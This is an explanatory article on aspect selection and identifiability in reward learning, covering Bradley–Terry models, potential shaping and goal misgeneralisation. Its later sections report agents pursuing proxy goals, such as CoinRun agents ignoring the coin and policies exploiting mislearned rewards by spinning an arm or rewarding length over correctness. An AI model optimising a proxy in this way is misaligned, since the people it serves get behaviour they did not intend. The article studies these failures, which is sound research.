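# Aspect selection in reward learning: which feature of a demonstrated outcome a model should attend to

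## What a demonstration or a preference label tells a learner

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers from human input what a person wants it to achieve. The input may be a demonstration of the task or a judgement that one result is better than another. Aspect selection is the part of that inference that determines which properties of an approved result led the person to approve it.

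Suppose a person guides a robot arm across a cluttered table to show it how to carry a cup of coffee. The path keeps the cup upright, close to the tabletop, and far from both a laptop and an apple. A human onlooker would probably conclude that the robot should keep the cup upright and away from the laptop, be unsure about the height, and ignore the apple. The onlooker knows that coffee spills and that laptops are expensive, but the recorded motion contains neither fact. This scene simplifies a simulation in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), where the cup's tilt, its height, and its distances from the laptop and a nearby person all count, while the apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen are distractors.

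### Copying the motion and inferring the reward

An outcome is what the learner sees, which may be a final state, a whole trajectory such as the path of the cup, or a written answer. A demonstration is an example of the task done as the teacher wants it done. A preference label records which of two outcomes a person preferred, but not why. A policy is a rule that determines a system's action in each situation, and a reward function is a rule that scores outcomes.

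Behaviour cloning, the most direct use of demonstrations, does not involve rewards. Engineers fit a policy to recorded pairs of observation and action, so that it gives high probability to whatever the demonstrator did at each point. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that demonstrations can capture behaviour that is hard to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup. But a policy that closely fits the recorded actions may still fail when the robot reaches a situation that the recordings do not cover.

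In reward learning, the learner first infers a reward function under which the teacher's choices make sense. When the input is demonstrations, this is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. Engineers then train a policy to earn that reward. One method, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls policy optimization, adjusts the policy's parameters step by step to increase the expected total reward.

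The two routes can produce different behaviour when somebody moves the laptop. A cloned policy may still swing the cup to the left, because the demonstrator swung left. A policy trained on "stay away from the laptop" will go round the other side. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) say in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that a cloned policy holds a correlation between situations and actions, whereas a learned reward captures why the behaviour is desirable and can therefore carry over to new situations. A learned reward does this only if it rests on the right aspect of the demonstration. A robot whose reward depends on distance from the apple will carry that error over to the new table and take detours to avoid the apple.

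### Aspects, features and weights

An aspect is any property of an outcome that the intended reward might depend on. The number of aspects has no natural limit. Bobu and colleagues note that a single path curving around a laptop fits a person who wants to avoid the laptop, but also one who likes curved paths.

A feature is an aspect expressed as a number φ(x) computed from an outcome x. In the simulation by Merker and colleagues, "stay clear of the laptop" becomes the horizontal distance from the gripper to the laptop, and "keep the cup upright" becomes a measure of how closely the gripper's vertical axis lines up with true vertical. For each feature, the program computes the number at the 21 recorded points of a path and adds up the 21 values. Roboticists often use "feature" for both the property and the number, but one property can be turned into a number in several ways. If the designers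 had used straight-line distance to the laptop instead, a robot could score well by holding the coffee high above the keyboard.

The standard reward function is a weighted sum of features:

R(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x)

Here φ₁ to φₖ are the k features and w₁ to wₖ are their weights. A positive weight rewards more of the feature, a negative weight penalises it, and a zero weight makes it irrelevant. Suppose the cup's distances from the laptop and from the apple both score 0.9 on the demonstrated path, on a scale from 0 to 1. A reward with weight 1 on laptop distance and 0 on apple distance gives that path 0.9, and so does a reward with the two weights swapped. Now suppose the table is rearranged, and the robot must choose between a path that scores 0.9 for laptop distance and 0.2 for apple distance, and a path with those scores reversed. The first path scores higher under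 the first reward and the second path scores higher under the second, even though both rewards gave the demonstrated path the same score.

Even a short list of features allows many possible preferences. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) simulated people's preferences about how a robot should hand over a mug, using five features: the mug's orientation and its distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each feature could have a weight of plus one, minus one or zero, which gives 242 possible preferences, excluding the case where every weight is zero. If a demonstration showed, for every feature, whether more or less of it would be better if it counted, the learner would still not know which features counted, and 31 of the 242 preferences would remain.

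A reward function can also be nonlinear. A neural network can score the raw positions of everything on the table, and the reward models that developers use to train chatbots score whole texts. Such a network has no separate weight for each feature, so it is harder to see which aspect it has learned. A researcher can test for an aspect by changing one property of an outcome, holding the others fixed, and checking whether the score changes.

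### Two models of human input

To reason from a person's choices back to a reward, a learner needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. For demonstrations the usual assumption is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of a demonstration grows with the exponential of its reward:

P(x | w) = exp(β R(x)) / Σ exp(β R(x′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every outcome x′ that the teacher could have produced, and makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β, which is never negative, measures how reliably the teacher acts on the reward. At β = 0, all paths are equally likely. A path whose reward is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely at β = 1, and about 20 times as likely at β = 3. The model can therefore describe a teacher who usually demonstrates good paths but sometimes demonstrates worse ones.

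The learner then searches for the weights that make the observed demonstrations most probable. For a linear reward with β fixed at 1, Bobu and colleagues show that each step of the search takes the average features of the demonstrations, subtracts the average features of the paths that the learner's current reward would produce, and shifts the weights in the direction of the difference. If the demonstrations average 0.9 for distance from the apple and the learner's own paths average 0.5, the apple's weight goes up. The laptop's weight goes up by the same amount if its gap is also 0.4. The calculation doesn't distinguish a distance that the teacher chose from one that came about by accident.

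Preference labels call for the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model with only two outcomes on offer. With β set to 1, the probability that a person prefers A to B is exp(R(A)) divided by exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)). Dividing top and bottom by exp(R(A)) gives the usual form:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of one gives about 0.73, and a difference of three gives about 0.95. For a linear reward, the difference is w·(φ(A) − φ(B)), so features on which A and B agree drop out, and the label gives evidence only about the weighted sum of the remaining differences. If A scores 0.5 higher than B on both uprightness and distance from the laptop, then a weight of 2 on uprightness alone, a weight of 2 on distance alone, and a weight of 1 on each all give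 the label the same probability.

Written answers raise the same difficulty, but with more aspects. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes how a person comparing two chatbot replies may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, while the model in training receives one signal that does not separate them. Hwang and colleagues observe that a comparison of two outcomes carries at most one bit of information about the person's reward, and learning one reward function this way often takes thousands of comparisons.

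### The question, stated exactly

When the reward is linear in features φ₁, …, φₖ computed from the outcomes, aspect selection means using demonstrations or preference labels to determine which of the weights w₁, …, wₖ are nonzero in the reward the teacher used to judge those outcomes.

Uncertainty about the aspect is a different problem from noisy labels. A teacher with a low β sometimes prefers the worse outcome, but these errors average out with enough examples, whereas uncertainty about the aspect may not shrink at all. If the apple is right against the laptop, every path passes both at the same distance, and even a thousand demonstrations from a flawless teacher would not show which one the teacher cares about. Theorists call uncertainty that remains after unlimited data of the same kind partial identifiability. Inattention falls somewhere between the two problems. *Robots That Know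 What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a teacher who cares about the laptop but concentrates on keeping the cup level, so the distance to the laptop varies between demonstrations. A robot that sees only the demonstrations cannot tell this teacher from one who is indifferent to laptops.

Disagreement between teachers is a separate problem from aspect selection, which arises in full even with one teacher who never changes their mind. If one person worries about the laptop and another about the tablecloth, no single w describes both, and someone has to decide whom to follow or how to combine them. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) lists the choice among several experts under "Who should demonstrate?", separately from "What should we imitate?".

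Aspect selection also assumes that the intended aspect is among the learner's features. If no feature measures distance from the laptop, no setting of the weights can represent what the teacher wants, and the learner will attribute the demonstration to a feature it does have. Bobu and colleagues address this problem with a robot that treats a correction its features explain badly as a sign that one is missing. The person then teaches the new feature by moving the arm from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance. Learning directly from raw positions needs no feature list, but it makes selection harder because many more functions fit the same few demonstrations.

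### Earlier forms of the question

Philosophers of language have studied a similar problem. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist who finds that speakers of an unknown language assent to the word "gavagai" exactly when a rabbit is in view. The linguist translates it as "rabbit", but the same observations fit a word for a brief stage in a rabbit's life, an undetached part of a rabbit, the scattered whole made up of all rabbits, or rabbithood. Pointing does not help, because whoever points at a rabbit points at all of these at once. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as that one would help, but the linguist must first know how the language expresses sameness and number.

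Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about how such a word divides up its reference. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2007) recounts the counterexamples other philosophers have offered since the 1970s. The same puzzle about pointing arises in reward learning, but Quine's conclusion need not follow. Rabbits and rabbit parts appear together in every possible scene, whereas anyone can move an apple somewhere else. There is also usually a fact about whether the teacher minds coffee near the laptop, even if the teacher has never put it into words.

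In robotics, the standard name for this question is "what to imitate". *Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008) lists it beside how, when and whom to imitate, and answers it with a metric that gives each component of a skill a weight and serves much the same purpose as w. To find the weights, a robot commonly compares several demonstrations made under slightly different conditions and treats whatever stays the same as essential. In one example, a robot learns to move a chess queen forward from demonstrations that begin with the hand in different places. It keeps only the part of the movement near the pieces, because that part stays the same while the start varies. The method is sensible, but it depends on what the teacher happened to vary. If the apple sits in one corner in every demonstration, distance from the apple may look as essential as anything else.

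Bensch and Hellström define this ambiguity in *On Ambiguity in Robot Learning from Demonstration*. In their example, a teacher steers a robot to a green ball and has it grip the ball, in a room that may hold balls and cubes in red, blue and green. The teacher means "collect balls", but the demonstration fits "grip green balls", "grip anything green" and "grip anything" equally well. Better sensors or more consistent teaching would not resolve the ambiguity, since a person watching could not be certain of the intention either.

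Bensch and Hellström define ambiguity as the number of hypotheses that remain about what the teacher wants. Two shapes (ball and cube) and three colours (green, red and blue) make six types of object, and the teacher might want any non-empty set of types, which gives 63 hypotheses. Demonstrating with a green ball leaves 32, adding a red ball leaves 16, and adding a blue ball leaves 8. The teacher has then shown every type of ball, but the robot still cannot exclude cubes, because a demonstration of wanted behaviour only rules out hypotheses too narrow to include it. Adding a third property with four values raises the initial count to 16,777,215.

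Restricting the hypotheses helps. If each property must either take one value or not matter, there are only 12 hypotheses, and the three balls rule out all but two, "grip any ball" and "grip anything". But the robot can then no longer represent a wish such as "grip a blue or a green ball". Bensch and Hellström also consider preferring the simplest hypothesis, using learning methods that generalise from what most demonstrations have in common, and getting human feedback on the robot's own attempts, which could supply the missing negative examples.

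Their measure gives every surviving hypothesis the same weight, even when the differences between them don't affect behaviour. In a room without cubes, "grip any ball" and "grip anything" produce the same actions, so the remaining ambiguity has no effect until someone brings in a cube.

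## When several rewards fit the same data

The robot's uncertainty between "grip any ball" and "grip anything" is a case of underspecification, in which several reward functions fit the training data but differ in ways that matter. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) apply the term to machine learning as a whole in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

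More data sometimes resolves underspecification. Partial identifiability is the underspecification that remains even with unlimited data from the same source, because the rival rewards would have produced exactly the same data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find this unsurprising, since a person can have several different reasons for doing the same thing.

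Economists who infer preferences from choices face the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that nobody can recover an agent's reward, beliefs and discounting from its behaviour without further restrictions. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the economists' standard model and a common form of inverse reinforcement learning are the same model.

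### Correct answers that are also long

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on pairs of chatbot answers. In every pair one answer is correct and long and the other is wrong and short, and people prefer the correct one 88% of the time. Let φ₁ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ₂ be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The feature difference is (1, 1) in every pair, so under the Bradley–Terry model the probability that people prefer the correct answer is σ(w₁ + w₂).

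Many different weights produce the right rate, but they lead to different predictions for a new kind of pair, in which a correct short answer is compared with a wrong long one. The feature difference for this pair is (1, −1), so the probability that the correct short answer is preferred is σ(w₁ − w₂).

| Weights (correctness, length) | Prefers correct long to wrong short | Prefers correct short to wrong long |
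|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |

A reward that penalises length, such as (3, −1), fits just as well and would prefer the correct short answer with probability 0.98.

Collecting more pairs of the original kind does not help. If people prefer the correct answer in m pairs out of n, the log-likelihood of the labels is

m log σ(w₁ + w₂) + (n − m) log(1 − σ(w₁ + w₂)).

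The weights affect the fit only through their sum. Even after a million labels, when the developer knows that the sum is very close to 2, every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 still fits equally well. Testing the model on fresh pairs of the same kind won't expose the problem, because all of these rewards predict those pairs equally well.

Labels on the new kind of pair determine the weights because they give w₁ − w₂. If people choose the correct short answer 88% of the time, that difference is 2 and the weights must be (2, 0). Labels on pairs of equally good answers that differ only in length would also work.

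In general, predictions stay the same when the weights change in a direction perpendicular to the span of the feature differences, which is the set of all vectors one can build by scaling the differences and adding them up. In the example, the span is the line through (1, 1), so adding any multiple of (1, −1) to the weights leaves every prediction about such pairs unchanged. Subtracting it twice turns (2, 0) into (0, 2). Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a version of this for whole environments. If a second environment allows feature differences outside the span of the first, then some wrong reward agrees with all possible feedback from the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second.

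### What a data source can determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe this problem for any kind of human input. They treat a data source as a function f, which takes a reward and returns what the learner would see with unlimited data. Rewards R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂), and these groups make up the invariance partition of f. With enough data, the learner can find the group that contains the true reward but cannot narrow it down further. For the pairs above, f returns the number σ(w₁ + w₂), so the groups are the lines on which w₁ + w₂ is constant.

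Whether that is good enough depends on what the reward is for. Let g be the function that takes a reward and returns whatever somebody wants to compute from it, such as the best of the available answers. The application tolerates the ambiguity if, for all R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Suppose the chatbot can give only a correct long answer or a wrong short one. Every reward on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 scores the correct answer higher, so the ambiguity does no harm. If the choice is instead between a correct short answer and a wrong long one, (2, 0) and (0, 2) rank the answers in opposite orders, and the condition fails.

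By this standard, preference labels can be very informative. Skalse and colleagues show that if a teacher compares all possible fragments of trajectories and makes errors exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts, unlimited labels determine the reward of every step that can occur in the environment. So the confusion between correctness and length comes from the developer's choice of pairs, not from preference labels as such.

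A teacher who never makes mistakes reveals less than one who sometimes does. The perfect teacher would choose the correct long answer every time, which shows only that w₁ + w₂ is positive, whereas a rate of 88% also shows how large the sum is. Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on seeing each pair many times.

In this framework, combining two data sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone if each can separate some rewards that the other cannot. But Skalse and colleagues find that most sources within one environment are ambiguous in similar ways, so they suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

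### Potential shaping

Two rewards can differ at almost every step and still recommend the same behaviour. The standard case is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. When action a leads from state s to state s′, replace the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The system gains a state's potential on entering it and gives it back on leaving. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state, which no action can change.

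Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate two results that Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. Shaping never changes which policy is optimal, and it is the only kind of added term guaranteed to have this property when the dynamics (the rules by which actions lead from one state to the next) are unknown.

For example, suppose a robot chooses one of two doors, takes whatever is in the room behind it, and stops. The left door leads to a room with coffee, and the right door leads to an empty one. The true reward is 1 for taking the coffee. If the coffee room has a potential of 1, all other states have a potential of 0, and there is no discounting, the shaped reward pays 1 for entering the coffee room and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for taking the coffee. The left door is worth 1 and the right door 0 under both rewards, so no demonstration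 in this building can distinguish the two rewards.

Then somebody moves the coffee to the other room. The shaped reward still works if it is given for reaching the room with the coffee. But many learners compute reward from only the current state and action, not the state that follows. Such a learner would have stored the shaped reward as "1 for choosing the left door", which now sends the robot into the room without coffee. More generally, Fu and colleagues explain that a shaped reward that depends on the old dynamics need not be equivalent to the true reward under new dynamics.

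### Differences in notation and differences in motive

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the ambiguities that matter from those that don't. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment. Adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, therefore gives an equivalent reward. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states differ only by such a shift and rescaling. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. They also include the case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which no observation can exclude because it makes any behaviour optimal.

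Different rewards can also fit the same data in current reward models for chatbots. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model that gives each answer an average score and a spread. Adding the same constant to every average, or multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same factor, doesn't change the preferences the model predicts.

Experimental unidentifiability occurs when two rewards fit the observed behaviour but would lead to different behaviour in another environment. Amin and Singh illustrate it with an agent that always takes the shortest path to square x in a walled grid. Only x may be rewarding, or square y may be rewarding too, but less so, and the agent passes through y only when doing so adds no steps. Rearranging the walls reveals that y attracts the agent. In another layout, the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away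 and y at most 4, which roughly indicates how much less y is worth.

Aspect ambiguity is experimental, meaning that new choices can resolve it. The weights (2, 0) and (0, 2), for example, lead to different choices between a correct short answer and a wrong long one. Ambiguity from potential shaping can be either experimental or representational. If the reward depends on the state that an action leads to, as in R′(s, a, s′), shaping leaves optimal behaviour unchanged under all dynamics, so the ambiguity is merely representational. If the learner has stored the shaping as a score for the left door, the ambiguity is experimental, because rearranging the building can change which behaviour is optimal.

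### How few environments are enough

Because the ambiguity is experimental, well-chosen experiments can remove it. Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can build any environment on a fixed set of d states. They scale rewards so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, and show that the number of environments needed to find every state's reward to within ε grows only as log(d/ε).

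The procedure works by repeated halving. The experimenter first pairs the states and lets the agent stay in its state or switch to the partner. The choice shows which of the two is better, and one environment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best otherwise. The experimenter adjusts α until the agent is indifferent, again for all states in parallel. For 64 states and an error of 0.01, this takes six environments to find the best state, at most six to find the worst, and six to place the others between them.

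Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody has that much control over a real environment. In a second study, the experimenter could only put up walls in a 10 × 10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Among the methods that used observations of the agent in a single maze, even the best had an error of more than 5 on at least one square.

A later paper, *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022), gives exact conditions for two environments to be enough to identify the reward. With one expert, a learner can assign any long-run values to the states and still find a reward that fits the expert's behaviour. A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics adds equations that link the two experts' state values. With |S| states, the reward is determined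 up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features makes identification easier.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that if the state includes something that evolves regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather, no number of experts is enough to identify the full reward. A teacher's liking for sunshine, for example, doesn't affect their behaviour, because no action brings sunshine about. For the same reason, a robot that is wrong about this liking will act no worse, as long as it can't control the weather.

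The choice of environments matters more than their number. Larian and colleagues compared a method that picks environments for the new feature differences they make possible with one that distributed the same number of queries at random. For demonstrations in small grids, the selective method used 4.3 environments on average and the random one used 5.2. In layouts held back for testing, the rewards taught selectively led to optimal behaviour, while those taught at random led to behaviour well below optimal. The teacher was a program that knew the true reward, so the results show what good teaching could achieve. A learner that has to discover the useful environments may do worse.

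### Linked, constant and ignored features

Data can fail to determine a feature's weight for different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

Some features always change together, as correctness and length do in the example. The data then determine a combination of their weights but not each weight separately. To find the separate weights, the developer needs examples in which one feature changes without the other.

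Some features never vary in the training data. If every answer is in English, the feature difference for language is always zero, so its weight has no effect on predictions for that data. Any weight fits the data equally well, and the developer needs at least some answers in another language to estimate it.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows both causes in a simulated world called Lavaland. The human input is a designer's reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer has in mind a map without lava, where a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same path. On a test map with lava, a robot that takes the written reward literally drives straight through it. In another version, the robot has two sensors that agree on every cell of the training map, but on the test map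 one sensor reads some cells as grass and the other reads them as the target. The written reward happens to rely on the second sensor, so a robot that takes it literally heads for those cells.

A feature that rarely varies causes much the same trouble as one that never varies. When Larian and colleagues drew random pairs of trajectories in a different grid world with lava, few pairs differed in whether they touched the lava, so many comparisons gave no information about the most important feature. Emergency stops did better there because the simulated human stops tended to come just before the lava.

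The remaining cause is an inattentive teacher, like the one who cares about the laptop but watches only the cup. The data then suggest a weight near zero for the laptop, which is wrong rather than undetermined. However, Merker and colleagues build on evidence that a robot can use statistical patterns in the demonstrations to detect features the teacher neglected.

### When identical behaviour is enough

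When all the fitting rewards lead to the same behaviour in one environment, the ambiguity is harmless for that environment and purpose, though not necessarily for others. This is the tolerance condition, and it is often met. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study are enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment the data came from. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) makes a similar point about a learner that faces the same task every day. It may never identify the reward, but after one demonstration it can copy what the human did.

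Skalse and Abate note, however, that one needs to know a person's true preferences to understand the person, but not to make a machine imitate the person. An engineer who uses the reward model to find out *why* one answer is better than another would reach a different explanation with (2, 0) than with (0, 2), even if both always led to the same choice.

The environment can also change, and then the claim fails badly. In the building with two doors, the left door never led to an empty room during training, so the demonstrations put no limit on the reward for going through it into one. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of data sources including demonstrations, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can give any value to an action whose consequences differ in the new environment. Their proof assumes that the reward may depend on the state an action leads to. Fu and colleagues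 rule this out and get a more hopeful result. If the true reward depends only on the current state, and the learner considers only rewards of that form, then under a mild condition on the dynamics the learned reward carries over to any other dynamics. But their theorem assumes that the expert's behaviour is known in every state, so it doesn't cover a kind of answer that no teacher ever judged.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much this ambiguity can hurt performance in new environments. Its experiments generated sets of ten environments with 20 states each, gave learners 100 demonstrations from a simulated expert, and measured the worst shortfall in reward across 1,000 new environments. In the sets whose environments all differed from one another to a similar degree, a reward learned in a single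 environment had a worst shortfall of 0.18. Spreading the demonstrations evenly over all ten reduced it to 0.03. Behaviour cloning from a single environment had a worst shortfall of 0.15, slightly better than the reward learned from a single environment. So the usual argument for learning rewards, that they carry over to new situations and copied actions do not, depends on first removing the ambiguity.

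When some environments were near duplicates and others were unlike the rest, spreading demonstrations evenly across them left a shortfall of 0.20. Letting the learner choose the environment for the next demonstration reduced it to 0.13. In a separate test with mazes, the learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally good.

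Villin and colleagues also split the possible error in a new environment into two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from directions in the space of reward weights that none of the training environments can reveal, so more demonstrations from those environments do not reduce it. Their guarantees cover small environments with rewards that are weighted sums of known features, so they do not apply directly to the neural networks that score chatbot answers.

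With chatbots, the change of environment can come from training itself. Under the weights (0, 2), a wrong long answer scores 2 and a correct short one scores 0. The original pairs never compare two such answers, but a policy trained on that reward will learn to produce long answers whether or not they are correct. *Preference learning in shades of gray* cites earlier studies that found that a reward model can predict familiar preferences very accurately and still be a poor guide for training, and that averaging several reward models reduces the problem without removing it.

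## Which aspect a learner settles on by default

Training returns a single reward function or policy even when many fit the data equally well. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one of them over the others. This bias depends on the network's architecture, what the network learned in earlier training, and how easily it can compute each feature from its input.

In the chatbot example with correct long answers and wrong short ones, a change of units is enough to give length more influence than correctness. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit those labels. Suppose both weights start at zero and the developer uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that most improves the fit. Correctness and length both differ by 1 in every pair, so their weights grow at the same rate and stop at (1, 1). Now suppose the labels stay the same but the program records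 length as 0 or 3 instead of 0 or 1. Each step then moves the length weight three times as far as the correctness weight, and training stops at (0.2, 0.6). The fit is as good as before, because 0.2 + 3 × 0.6 = 2. But under this model, the probability that a correct short answer is preferred to a wrong long one is 0.17, compared with 0.50 under the first model.

### The coin at the end of the level

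The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and the coin is at the far right, with obstacles in between. Only the coin earns a reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in new conditions keeps its skills but acts as if it were maximising a different reward from the intended one.

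Counting coins would have made the failure look milder than it was. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but the baseline for getting it merely in passing was 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. (The same work describes another agent, ACE, that did go for the coin after further learning on test levels without any reward.)

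In training, "go right" and "get the coin" earned exactly the same reward, so reward alone could not determine which goal the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a substitute goal instead of the intended one when the substitute relies on simpler features or provides more frequent guidance. Going right plausibly does both, because the direction is the same in every level and the agent can follow it at every step, whereas it must learn to recognise the coin, which gives a reward only once. This explanation is an inference from the result, since the experiments did not measure how hard each goal was to learn.

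The coin also lay next to a wall, so "go to the wall" fitted the training levels too. To test this, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The agent's critic, which predicts future reward and guides the training of the policy, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. So the policy had settled on moving right and the critic on the wall, even though both were trained on the same levels.

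Langosco and colleagues found that agents behaved much better when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. Other tasks needed more variation. In a maze where Langosco and colleagues had always put cheese in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

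### Colour, shape and the order of training

In another maze, the researchers trained the agent to reach a yellow line placed at random, so location had no bearing on the goal. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding runs in which the red line blocked the way, the agent followed colour rather than shape and went for the gem 89% of the time.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring, then measured each agent's choices between 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did, and the cross had the strongest influence of all. Both studies used convolutional networks, a standard architecture for images, so the general type of network cannot explain the difference. However, the images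 and training procedures differed in many ways, so this evidence does not support a general rule such as "networks prefer colour".

The agents' choices were still far from random. Brown and Young fitted a score to each object for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The training had not required consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects.

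Agents trained on one object and then on another also continued to value features of the first, even when the second lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent learned less about the feature that was new. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then on black crosses would come to value crosses more but gain relatively little attraction to black. Reversing the order of training could change the final preferences significantly.

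### When the learned reward rises and the true reward falls

In these games, the reward was correct but the policy settled on the wrong aspect. When a system learns the reward from people, the learned reward can depend on the wrong aspect before any policy is trained. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this in three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm's tip to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, a program with access to the true reward labelled 52,326 pairs of trajectories. The researchers fitted a small neural network to the labels and trained a policy on the learned reward. For comparison, they trained another policy directly on the true reward.

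In the table, the first number in each pair is for the policy trained on the learned reward, and the second is for the policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new labels | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

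The two kinds of reward have different scales, so only comparisons within a cell are meaningful. In every task, the learned reward scores the worse policy higher. That policy did what the learned reward favoured, so poor training cannot explain its worse performance.

In the feeding task, nearly all recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, whereas the true reward used the distance between them. The two agree in front of the face, but the signed difference continues to improve as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head.

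The reaching failure came from distractor features, which are inputs that do not affect the true reward. They included the arm's joint angles and angular velocities. States with high velocity happened to have slightly higher reward in the training data, and the trained robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of distractors the researchers removed. Removing them did not help with feeding, because the signed difference comes from an input that affects the true reward.

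Label noise made the problem worse. Tien and colleagues simulated teachers who chose according to the Boltzmann model with β = 1, gave too little weight to early events, skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad, or gave the wrong label 10% of the time. Random errors average out in a simple linear model as labels accumulate, but these networks were more sensitive to them. In one set of runs with the Boltzmann teacher, more data appeared to make the resulting policy worse even though fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong. Accuracy on held-out labels was a poor guide to the policy's quality, since some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

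The most striking failure came from hiding relevant information. In one feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when its reward model had all the relevant features. Without the features that described the food, it succeeded only 4% of the time, because it brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same information hidden. So the reward model needed those features to learn the goal of the task, even though the robot could feed someone without them.

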